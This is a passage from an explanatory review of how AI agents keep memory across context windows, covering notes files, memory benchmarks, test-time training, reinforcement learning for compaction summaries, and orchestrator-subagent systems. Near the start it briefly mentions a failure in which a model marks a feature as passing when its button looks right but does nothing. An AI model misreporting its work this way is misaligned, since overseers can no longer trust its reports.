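3. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would.
4. If the test succeeds, it saves the code and marks the feature as passing.

The next session starts with an empty context. Working on one feature at a time makes a session less likely to end with half-finished code, and later instances can see from the list how much is left. The browser test is meant to catch a third failure, in which the model accepts a button that looks right but does nothing. The list is in JSON, a rigid data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

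This arrangement of successive instances suits work that splits into features with clear tests. But if the first session made a bad design decision, all later sessions had to carry it out because of the list. Prabaker and Wilson report that the newer Opus 4.6 could build coherently for two hours without being given one feature at a time, so their team stopped doing that but kept the shared files. A research project would be harder to set up this way, since nobody can list 200 lemmas at the start and mark them all as unproved.

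### Where a memory fails

A wrong answer can mean that the agent never wrote the fact down, that its search missed the note, or that the model had the fact in context and still got the answer wrong. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tell these apart by replacing parts of the memory with perfect ones. They simulate 50 to 200 sessions of work, such as collecting research papers or planning a budget, and ask the same questions under three conditions. Let A₁ be the agent's accuracy with its own notes and search, A₂ its accuracy with its own notes and a perfect search, and A₃ its accuracy when it gets the relevant passages of the original history. Then

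loss from retrieval = A₂ − A₁

loss from writing = A₃ − A₂

loss from use = 1 − A₃

If accuracy were 50% at baseline, 60% with perfect search and 90% with perfect notes, perfect search would add 10 points and perfect notes another 30. Perfect search also returns competing facts, such as another project's budget, so the model still has to pick the right one.

The study covered ten memory systems and six models in over 400 runs. The same wrong answer often needed different repairs in different systems, and a stronger model helped only with the stages it performed itself. Accuracy collapsed on questions whose answer depends on a whole series of updates, such as how often a value has changed. This happened even with the full history in context, so better storage can't fix it. The poor results on the cup task in LEAPS fit this pattern. Replacing the model that maintained the notes made some systems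 lose facts they had previously kept, but barely affected systems that relied on search.

Other benchmarks also show that memory systems fail at different stages. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61% to 62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the right memory. But on tasks where a memory conflicted with other evidence, 96% of LightMem's errors were retrieval failures, while 74% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval. Better search would therefore help LightMem much more than A-Mem on these tasks.

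The categories can also overlap. One case in *MemFail* (2026) concerns Amara, who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the system retrieved a note that she does so "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". *MemFail* counts this as a retrieval failure because the store contained enough information to recover the condition, but the note's vague wording also contributed to the error.

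Outdated notes are a problem even when the search works. *StaleBench* (2026) compares two set-ups that returned the same top note for every question. When the notes had no visible dates, the accuracy of the answers still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. Sorting notes by date can put the current version first but leave older, contradictory versions below it. Removing the old version works better, but the system has to recognise that two notes are about the same fact, and current systems are bad at this.

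This problem is worse in a research log. If an instance records that a lemma holds and later finds a gap in the proof, every later note that used the lemma is also out of date. *MemDerive* (2026) traces such errors back through the facts behind an answer until it reaches a result that is wrong even though all its inputs are right. This requires a complete map of which facts depend on which, which the benchmark has but an agent would have to build for itself.

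### Notes compared with the full history

If the whole history still fits in the context window, a memory system helps only if the agent does better with it than with the full history in context. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 701 tasks, each with several dependent parts. In one set, the agent buys a product and must later choose others that are compatible with it. In another, the agent answers a series of questions that experts drew from the central argument of a mathematics or physics paper, and later questions build on earlier results. Each part is a separate session, and the agent gets either the full text of all earlier sessions or whatever its memory system retrieves.

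The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the same small OpenAI model, which appears in the paper as both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1-mini. The first three memory systems search a store of past text, while Mem0 and Letta use a model to rewrite past text as notes. The average also includes shopping and travel planning, where almost every attempt failed.

| Memory | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average of all five sets | Seconds per part |
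|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 | 74 |
| BM25 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 | 107 |
| Embeddings | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 | 107 |
| GraphRAG | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 | 90 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 | 115 |
| Letta | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 | 133 |

Memory clearly helped with web search, where the record of a task averaged 122,000 tokens. Retrieval with BM25, which matches words, more than quadrupled the success rate. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports a smaller gain on BrowseComp-Plus, the test from which He and colleagues built their search tasks. A memory folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on that test from 60.4% to 67.2%.

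The results from He and colleagues don't show that external memory consistently helped with mathematics and physics, although they write that it did. The five systems that rewrite history into notes averaged 16% in mathematics and 33% in physics, both below the scores with the full history. Systems that search past text scored about the same as the full history. There were only 40 mathematics problems and 20 physics problems, so GraphRAG's 10-point lead in physics amounts to two problems. The records in these sets were also short, at 14,000 to 18,000 tokens, so a memory system had little to improve on. Partial scores in travel planning followed the same order, with agents meeting 52% of the travellers' constraints with the full history, 49% on average with search, and 24% with rewritten notes.

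One reason may be that the full history keeps the exact wording and order of earlier work, and a proof often needs the exact wording. Another may be that nobody had trained the model to use these memory systems. The results favour keeping the original text for as long as it fits and searching it once it no longer fits, at least with a model of this strength. None of the options comes close to solving the problem, and with all of them, success fell as the agent got further into a chain of dependent parts.

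### Wrong notes and better note-takers

A false note can be worse than no note. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, describes an instance that saved a mistaken note about its location while playing Pokémon. In all five later runs that started from this memory, Claude fell through the same trapdoor. Serval's altered counter also persisted until something corrected it, and a false note in a file can mislead every instance that reads it.

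Anthropic addresses this with a separate process it calls dreaming, which reviews the notes and past session records between tasks and rewrites the notes. In Martin's example, it corrected the location and the agent avoided the trap. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the process can draw on the sessions of many agents, so a mistake that several parallel instances each made once can show up as a pattern. Martin calls the Pokémon result anecdotal. He says other evaluations also improved, but gives no figures for them.

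Newer models write much better notes. After 14,000 steps of Pokémon, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files and had won three gym badges. Its notes included lessons from its failures, such as which wall it had confirmed was solid along its whole length. A proof search needs the same kind of notes about its dead ends. Opus 4.6 is also a better player in general, so this comparison can't show how much the notes contributed. Giving Opus's notes to Sonnet would be a better test.

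### Learning in the weights

To store experience in the weights, a developer trains the model to make some text more likely. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

and one training step changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. In test-time training, these steps happen while the model is working on a task. Continual learning is the broader aim of a model that learns from one task after another and keeps what it knew before. The raw record of a run is poor training material, because the model would also learn to reproduce its errors, so much of the work goes into choosing better text.

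In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters separately for each puzzle in ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. They rotated and rearranged those examples to make more training data. The model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. Each puzzle had its own set of changes to the model, so what it learned from one puzzle did not carry over to the next.

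In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried to make a model retain what it reads. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads a passage, writes study notes about it, trains on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with study notes, after reinforcement learning had taught it to write useful ones. But as it learned more passages in a row, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

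In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) replaced a long context with weight updates. Their 3-billion-parameter model attends only to recent text but keeps training some of its layers on what it reads. At 128,000 tokens, it predicted text about as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse than the full-attention model at needle-in-a-haystack tests, which require finding a specific detail in a long text. This suggests that the updates kept the gist of the text but lost exact details.

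### Why new knowledge overwrites old

The smallest case of this problem is a single table of numbers, S, that should return the value v when multiplied by the key k. A training step on the squared error gives

S′ = S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ

With η = 1 and a key of length one, S′k is exactly v, so the table has learned the new fact in one step. But the result for any other key k′ also changes, by (k·k′)(v − Sk). If the two keys overlap by 0.3 and the new fact required a change of 10, the answer for the old key moves by 3, whether or not it was right before. (Gated DeltaNet layers apply a version of this rule to their running state, so they already learn in this limited sense while a run lasts.)

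The same interference occurs in a full model, where nearly all knowledge shares the same weights. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with the new, or by freezing the weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a typical adapter has two tables of 16 by 8,192 numbers, which together are 0.4% of the original's size. At that ratio, an adapter for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 0.5 GB, as much as the cache for 1,700 tokens. If it could hold what matters from a week of work, it would take far fewer resources to serve than a long context. But each training pass takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading the same text, and someone has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other things.

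Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that it trains its code-suggestion model on users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day. This is continual learning in a commercial product, but all users share the resulting model, so it doesn't give one instance a lasting memory of its own project. The memory products that Anthropic describes, including dreaming, store text.

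### Whether notes can replace learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), argues that notes are a poor substitute for practice. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn this way, however good the instructions. He thinks human workers become valuable over months through many small corrections that they could never fully write down.

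The best argument for notes is that a language model has already practised proofs and programs in training, so what it lacks on the second day of a project is mostly information about that project, which it can write down. Martin's experience partly supports this. He finds that stronger models are better at turning an experience into guidance that a later session can use, and that they do worse when developers prescribe what kinds of memories to keep. People can also read and correct notes, any number of instances can share them, and they still work after the developer releases a new model, whereas an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with.

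For a project that lasts a few days, the case for notes seems stronger to me. A fact like "the wide lock makes refunds hang" can be written down without losing anything, and the weight-based methods above are worst at exact details of this kind. Patel's objection is stronger for judgement, such as knowing which of twenty approaches to a proof is worth another day. The successive instances in *MemoryArena* could look up the earlier lemmas and still mostly failed to prove the last one. That fits the objection, but it would also happen if the model was too weak for the mathematics.

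## Training models to think across many context windows

The agents that did badly with external memory in *MemoryArena* had not been trained to use those memory systems. Developers used reinforcement learning to teach current models to reason at length, and they can also use it to train a model to work from its own notes.

### One reward for a long run

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and any other attempt earns 0. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. In a common version, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and each gets the score

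score = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score.

A single score for a run of 100,000 tokens doesn't show which steps helped. A wrong turn at token 20,000 and the discovery that rescued the run at token 60,000 get equal credit, and training can distinguish them only by averaging over many runs. This is the credit assignment problem. Hard tasks can also produce no signal, because every score is zero when all attempts fail. If 1% of attempts succeed, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time.

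Long attempts are also slow. At 100 tokens per second, 96,000 tokens take 16 minutes, and GRPO can't score a group until its slowest attempt has finished. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompactionRL* that compaction makes this worse, because some attempts need several summaries and others none. Training on other problems continues while the group waits, so by the time it is scored, its finished attempts come from an outdated version of the model.

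The final reward is also a poor measure of a summary's quality. Suppose a summary leaves out the cause of a bug, but the agent finds the cause again and fixes it. The run earns a reward of 1, and training makes summaries like this one more likely. If a careless edit after an excellent summary makes the run fail, training makes summaries like that one less likely.

### Delethink

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, found a way to train across resets without any explicit summaries. A process is Markovian if what happens next depends only on its present state and not on how it got there. Their method, Delethink, forces reasoning into this form:

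1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software clears the context. It keeps only the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software clears the context again.
4. After at most five of these chunks, a program checks the answer. All the chunks share the reward.

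The model can therefore think for 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens with only about 8,000 in context at a time. It carries over only the end of its reasoning, word for word, so an early result is lost unless the model keeps restating it.

The researchers used Delethink to train R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, on about 40,000 competition math problems. For comparison, they trained the same model to reason for up to 24,000 tokens in a single context. Delethink scored higher on three sets of competition problems, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. It matched or slightly beat ordinary training on science questions and programming, although neither was in its training data. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning did 5.5% worse than Delethink, so the later chunks helped.

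The difference was larger when the models could think for longer than they had in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at around 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, which takes 31 chunks, though it had never used more than five in training. This may be because the thirtieth chunk resembles the third, since each contains a question, some recent reasoning and room to continue. An ordinary model at 128,000 tokens is working in a context far longer than any it was trained on.

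Aghajohari and colleagues then trained the model for another 150 steps on harder problems, with a limit of 96,000 tokens. It scored 49% on AIME 2024, and its attempts averaged 36,000 tokens. They had no ordinary model to compare it with because they couldn't afford to train one at that length.

The researchers estimate that training with attempts averaging 94,000 tokens would take 27 H100-months for ordinary reasoning and 7 for Delethink (an H100-month is one of these chips running for a month). They extrapolated both figures from the time of a single training step. At 24,000 tokens, where they ran both methods in full, a step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 without, a much smaller saving. Delethink has to process the carried-over tokens twice, so below about 30,000 tokens it needs slightly more arithmetic than ordinary reasoning. It was still faster at 24,000 because its small cache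 lets each chip work on more attempts at once.

### Resets without training

Much of Delethink's benefit doesn't depend on the training. The researchers also applied the resets to R1-Distill models that had not been trained with them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024, one context | AIME 2024, resets | AIME 2025, one context | AIME 2025, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
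| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

Resets also raised the score of the model with ordinary 24,000-token training by nearly 4%, almost as much as the training had. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a short context contains no sign that the model's budget is running out, so the model gives up later. If so, part of the gain comes from more thinking rather than better thinking. The gain is also much smaller for the largest model, which is a reason not to expect it in frontier models.

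These results weaken the claim that Delethink teaches a model to write a special state before each reset. Ordinary reasoning about competition problems already seems to restate most of what the model needs to continue. Two larger open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, also kept nearly all their accuracy without this training when the chunks were 16,000 tokens long, but lost some when the chunks were 8,000.

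To find a task where the method would fail, the researchers gave these two models crosswords, where every word already found constrains the rest. The models did about as well with resets as without them on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids. A proof search is more like the large crossword. If each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, the 4,000 that Delethink carries over can't hold the latest attempt in full. The model would have to copy its list of dead ends into the end of every chunk, and training on competition problems does little to teach that habit.

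### Training the summary with the agent

CompactionRL trains the model to write explicit summaries. Li and colleagues first measured how much summary quality matters by changing only the model that wrote summaries for the agent, GLM-4.7-Flash. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3 30B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with those by the stronger Qwen3.5 27B. A model could therefore solve more tasks by summarising better, without getting better at programming.

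In training, the agent writes a summary when fewer than about 10,000 tokens of its window remain. It then continues with the summary and its last two turns in full, and can do this up to three times. The summary's tokens count as model actions, just like code edits, and share the final reward.

CompactionRL replaces the group of attempts with a second model, the critic, which learns to predict the reward from the current context. Tokens get credit when the outcome is better than the critic predicted at that point. This needs only one attempt per problem, so no attempt has to wait for others. CompactionRL also weights every token equally, because a run with more compactions would otherwise count for more.

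A further correction deals with time. The software trains on each part of a run separately, and without a correction it would treat the final reward as if it came right after each part. An early summary would then get as much credit as the last edit. Li and colleagues multiply the score within each part by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model generated after that part and γλ is slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.99999, a summary followed by 100,000 more tokens would get 37% of the credit it would get at the very end. For the larger of their two models, leaving out this correction lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4% to 63.0%, and leaving out the equal weighting lowered it to 60.0%.

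The next table compares ways of training GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters, 80,000-token window) and GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters, 64,000-token window). Each score is the percentage of tasks solved with compaction switched on.

| Reinforcement learning | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
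| Without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With compaction, summaries left out of the training | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

Ordinary training raised Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.3% to 52.5% when it worked in a single window, but made it worse at continuing from summaries (second row). Practice on long tasks in one context evidently doesn't always carry over to tasks that span several.

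CompactionRL also beat training with a longer window. Air trained and tested with 160,000 tokens of full history solved 64.0% of SWE-bench tasks and 22.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks, below CompactionRL on both. The comparison isn't quite equal, since four windows of 80,000 tokens allow twice as much text in total, but few tasks seem to have needed the extra space. When the researchers limited the trained model to a single compaction, it still scored 65.3%, against 59.1% with none. The evidence therefore mostly concerns the first compaction and hardly covers the problem of repeatedly summarising summaries.

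Li and colleagues tested whether the summaries themselves improved by having Claude Opus 5 grade them from 0 to 5 on 79 tasks. The average grade was 3.30 after ordinary training and 3.52 after CompactionRL, and the confidence interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.42. The grade for preserving the task's requirements rose from 3.67 to 4.00. The grade for preserving failures and rejected approaches, which is probably more important for research, rose only from 3.38 to 3.48.

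In one example, the model with ordinary training wrote a summary that recorded an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded. After compaction, the agent relied on this summary, kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and failed the task.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

When a run with three summaries fails, CompactionRL still does not identify which summary was responsible. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) scores each summary separately, based on the idea that after a good summary, the model should act as it would have with the original history.

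The agent continues from the summary as usual. The software then computes how likely the model was to write that same continuation after the summary and after the original history. The difference, which they call distortion, is roughly

D = Σ log [p(token | summary) / p(token | original history)]

with the sum running over the tokens the agent wrote before the next compaction. The summary's reward is −D, on top of the usual reward for solving the task.

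In the Slipstream example, the agent's summary dropped Tom, so the agent moved on to Declan. Suppose the model gave "Declan" a probability of 0.9 after the summary but 0.1 after the original history, in which Tom still needed a final check. That token adds log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the distortion and reduces the summary's reward by the same amount. The same comparison also trains the agent's later steps, by favouring the tokens that the original history makes more likely, and neither use requires extra attempts.

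Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B with a 32,000-token window. Their baseline was GRPO with the same compaction and only the final reward. RECAP raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a gain of about seven questions out of 150, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. GRPO with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored higher than RECAP on both, by one point on BrowseComp-Plus (63.8%) and by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (55.5%).

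A model apparently has to learn to use its own summaries as well as write them. Adding only RECAP's reward for summaries to GRPO lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.5 points and raised it on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1. Most of RECAP's gain appeared when the agent also learned to act well after a summary. CompactionRL had similar results on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the improvement appeared before training included the summaries.

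Like Slipstream's check, this reward covers only a short stretch of work after compaction, so in long research it misses a dead end that becomes relevant after the next compaction. It also favors summaries that make the model act as it would with the original history. If that history is full of errors and the model has begun to repeat them, a summary that makes it keep repeating them earns a high reward.

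Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, avoid the second problem by training only on short contexts, where the model still works well. They let a model reason for 4,000 tokens and sample several continuations. They then train a separate model to summarise the reasoning, rewarding it according to how well its summary predicts those continuations, and leave the reasoning model unchanged.

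A simple average over all tokens would favour copying the last few lines, because the next words usually depend on the most recent ones. Cao and Xie therefore give more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from the full text than from its ending alone, since earlier text helps predict them.

A test with 64 separate multiplication problems in one prompt shows how much of the benefit comes from the training. The test used the reasoning model R1-Distill 1.5B, and the software cut the model's context every 2,048 tokens.

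| What the model continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full history | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of its place in the list, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

With the full history, accuracy on the last problems fell below 5%, though they were no harder than the first ones and didn't depend on them. Discarding text was enough to recover most of the loss. The trained summariser added about nine points over the untrained one, largely because more of its summaries listed which problems were finished (90%, against 52% before training). The same kind of reminder kept the counter correct in Serval's experiment.

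On 220 competition problems and three kinds of puzzle, the trained summariser beat both ordinary reasoning and an untrained summariser in all nine comparisons with a budget of 32,000 tokens. It scored up to 7.7 points higher than ordinary reasoning and up to 12 points higher than the untrained summariser. With 128,000 tokens, it beat ordinary reasoning by 10 points on AIME problems. The reasoning models had only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Cao and Xie chose them partly because they handle long contexts poorly, which left plenty of room to improve.

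### Branches and worked examples

A more direct way to test whether a summary helps is to run the same attempt with and without it. *ReSum* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. Partway through an attempt, the software inserts a phrase such as "In summary" and lets the model continue. If the model began a summary by itself, the software instead removes the phrase and has the model continue from there. Because both versions share the same beginning, a difference in success over enough pairs is evidence about the summary rather than earlier luck. The training also gives a small reward for summarising, whether or not the answer is right.

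Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 41.6% across six mathematics tests with this method and 37.6% with GRPO. Its attempts were also 18.6% shorter than with DGPO, a stronger variant of GRPO. These attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long, and the software never cleared the context. The gain therefore shows that pausing to restate progress can help, much as reciting the evidence helped GPT-4o, but the experiment did not test whether a model can continue after its original reasoning is gone.

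Sandlund trained his document reader on worked examples, which avoided the problem of deciding what reward an instance should get for its part of a shared job. Reinforcement learning would also have had little good behaviour to reward, because the base model, Qwen3.6 35B, seldom divided a document sensibly by itself. When he later added reinforcement learning, with another model grading the parts, the system drifted towards simpler strategies and did worse. Every handoff in the worked examples is correct by construction, but someone has to know in advance how to divide the task correctly.

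OOLONG-synth tests how well a model counts and compares items scattered through a document. On 40,000-token documents, the trained model scored 0.535 with 8,000 tokens per instance. The base model scored 0.388 with the whole document in context, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.600. Sandlund concludes that his model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on longer documents. That holds at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but at 160,000 his model was nine points behind. Each length had only 30 questions.

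His results on RULER also show that successive instances lose more as the chain grows. The score for following a changing variable fell from 1.00 at 40,000 tokens to 0.64 at 320,000. The score for finding hidden sentences, which instances can do in parallel, stayed perfect. But the score for finding the most common words, also a parallel task, fell from 1.00 to 0.18 because the reports that instances passed upwards left out too much.

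### What developers say about their own models

Some companies say they already train products this way. According to Sandlund's survey, OpenAI says trained compaction was part of training its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Cursor says the same of its programming model, Composer. Li and colleagues, three of whom were interns at Z.ai at the time, report that CompactionRL is part of the training of the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, but they don't compare versions of the model with and without it. These claims make it likely that the method works well enough on large models to justify the expense, but they don't show how much it improves them.

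Results from later OpenAI models are also inconclusive. In Salle and colleagues' tests, compacting the context earlier hurt GPT-5.3-Codex's performance but not GPT-5.4's. OpenAI may have trained both models for compaction, but if so, that training doesn't guarantee good results outside OpenAI's own harness.

### Minutes of practice for weeks of work

Leaving aside the claim about GLM-5.2, the largest model trained in these studies has 106 billion parameters, and most have fewer than ten billion. The runs are also short by the standards of research. CompactionRL allowed the most text, with four windows of 80,000 tokens, which an instance could write in under an hour at 100 tokens per second. At that speed, Delethink's longest reasoning, about 140,000 tokens, would take about 23 minutes.

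Developers can't simply repeat the same training on longer projects. Delethink's main run had 1,000 steps with 1,024 attempts in each. If each attempt were a week of research, a single instance would need about 20,000 years to complete them all. A company could run the attempts within each step in parallel, but each step starts from the model produced by the previous one, so 1,000 steps would still take 19 years. Even the 100 steps that Li and colleagues used for GLM-4.5-Air would take almost two years. Overlapping some steps would shorten this, but the model would then train on outdated attempts.

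Models will therefore have to learn on tasks of minutes or hours and apply the skill to longer ones. Some evidence suggests they can. Delethink went from five chunks in training to 31 in testing, and Cao and Xie trained on 4,000 tokens of reasoning and saw gains at 128,000. Both results come from small models on problems where little from much earlier in the reasoning matters.

The other obstacle is grading. Every study here tested its models on tasks with checkable answers, and most also needed such answers for training. A program can check a bug fix by running tests, but no program can determine whether a week spent on a new research direction was worthwhile. Cao and Xie's method needs no answers, so a developer could use it on open-ended research today. But it would train the summariser to keep whatever the model needs for the next stretch of reasoning. It would do little to make the summariser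 record a failed approach that the model might try again three days later, because that record would have almost no effect on the next stretch.

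## Experiments with an orchestrator and subagents

An instance that compacts its own history has to guess what it will need later. An orchestrator has an easier problem when it delegates to a subagent, because it specifies what it needs before the work starts and the subagent's report only has to answer that request.

Suppose the instance repairing the shop's payment program has found that each retry sends a new payment ID. Before it changes this, it needs to know what else depends on the ID, which means reading dozens of files. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, treat delegation as four choices that the orchestrator makes for every subagent:

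1. The instruction: find all code that reads the payment ID and report what would break if a retry reused the old one.
2. The context: the cause of the double charges, the rule against changing the database, and the failed attempt to lock the whole payment function. An hour of test results stays out.
3. The tools: searching and reading files, but not editing them.
4. The model: a cheaper one will do for reading.

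The subagent starts with only the instruction and the selected context. In AOrchestra, it can take up to 50 steps, then returns a short result, references to useful files and any error messages. The orchestrator adds these to its own context and either delegates the next part or gives its final answer. Delegating and answering are its only actions, so it never fills its window with files or test output.

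If ten subagents each use 80,000 tokens and return 1,000, the orchestrator's context grows by 10,000 tokens instead of 800,000. That is 1% of a million-token window instead of 80%. The subagents still use 800,000 tokens in total, but attention takes less computation over short contexts, and the subagents can save time by working in parallel.

The orchestrator's instructions also take up space in its window. At 2,000 tokens each, ten of them would use twice as much as the ten reports. A subagent also tends to leave out whatever nobody asked about. If it notices that refunds are rounded wrongly, it may well not mention this, and the orchestrator has no way to find out.

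### How much to tell a subagent

Ruan and colleagues varied how much context an orchestrator passed to its subagents on 50 research questions from the GAIA set, keeping the subagents' model and tools the same. They report that the system answered 96% of the questions correctly when the orchestrator chose what to pass on, 86% when it passed on only an instruction, and 84% when it passed on its full history.

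These averages differ slightly from the paper's scores by difficulty level, which are consistent with 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard tasks. With those task counts, the three set-ups solved 42, 42 and 46 tasks, or 84%, 84% and 92%. A lead of four tasks could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with the evidence that irrelevant text makes models perform worse, but it is too small for a developer to use in deciding how much context to pass.

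The comparison with a single agent is also shaky. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of GAIA's 165 tasks at $0.79 each, while one instance in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls solved 49.1% at $0.07 each. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran both systems in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, and AOrchestra scored 76.4% and the single agent 69.1%. The gap shrank from 31 points to 7, mostly because the single agent scored 20 points higher than before. On GAIA2, where events such as a reply to an email can change the task partway through, AOrchestra scored 39.8% and the single agent 46.9%.

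### Recursive language models

An orchestrator can write a program that starts the subagents, instead of writing each one's instructions itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long input as a variable in a Python session. The orchestrator sees the input's length and opening, and writes code to search it or split it up. That code can call a model on any piece and store the answers in other variables. The orchestrator sees only the start of what the code prints. To classify 3,000 items, for example, it can write a loop that gives 100 items to each of 30 subagents and counts the labels, so it doesn't have to read their reports.

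The table shows scores with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the subagents. CodeQA has questions about program code, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions with 1,000 documents each. This version of OOLONG requires a model to classify nearly every item in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of items.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
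|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no subagents | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| One level of subagents | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Up to three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input didn't fit in its 272,000-token context window. On that test and on CodeQA, keeping the text outside the context was enough. OpenCode, an ordinary programming harness, did slightly better with the input in a file than the recursive model did with one level of subagents.

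Subagents helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line of the input. On OOLONG, they raised the recursive model's score from 36 to 56, but that is only 12 points higher than GPT-5 alone, or about six of the 50 tasks. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs was much larger, but that test has only 20 questions.

The 0.1 for compaction is the result that Salle and colleagues cite as a task where compaction fails. It is poor evidence for this. The input is only 32,000 tokens, so it probably never triggered compaction, and GPT-5 scored the same with everything in context. (Where compaction did happen, a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.)

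A BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 on average with one level of subagents, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that just having GPT-5-mini read the input once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG, the recursive model cost about three times as much on average as GPT-5 alone. The software ran all subagents one after another, so running them in parallel could be much faster.

These tests all supply a long text, whereas a research instance writes much of the text it works from. The closest test to that is LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. Its score on chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its score in mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score recovered to 32.0% and the overall score reached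 65.6%. Some of the gain probably comes from running programs, which helps with chess even without subagents. The drop in mathematics suggests that a model can lose more from dividing a problem badly than it gains from short contexts.

### A replication, and deeper recursion

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models, using 20 tasks and one run per setting.

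| Model and test | Model alone | One level of subagents | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, finding one hidden item | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, finding one hidden item | 100 | 90 | 90 |
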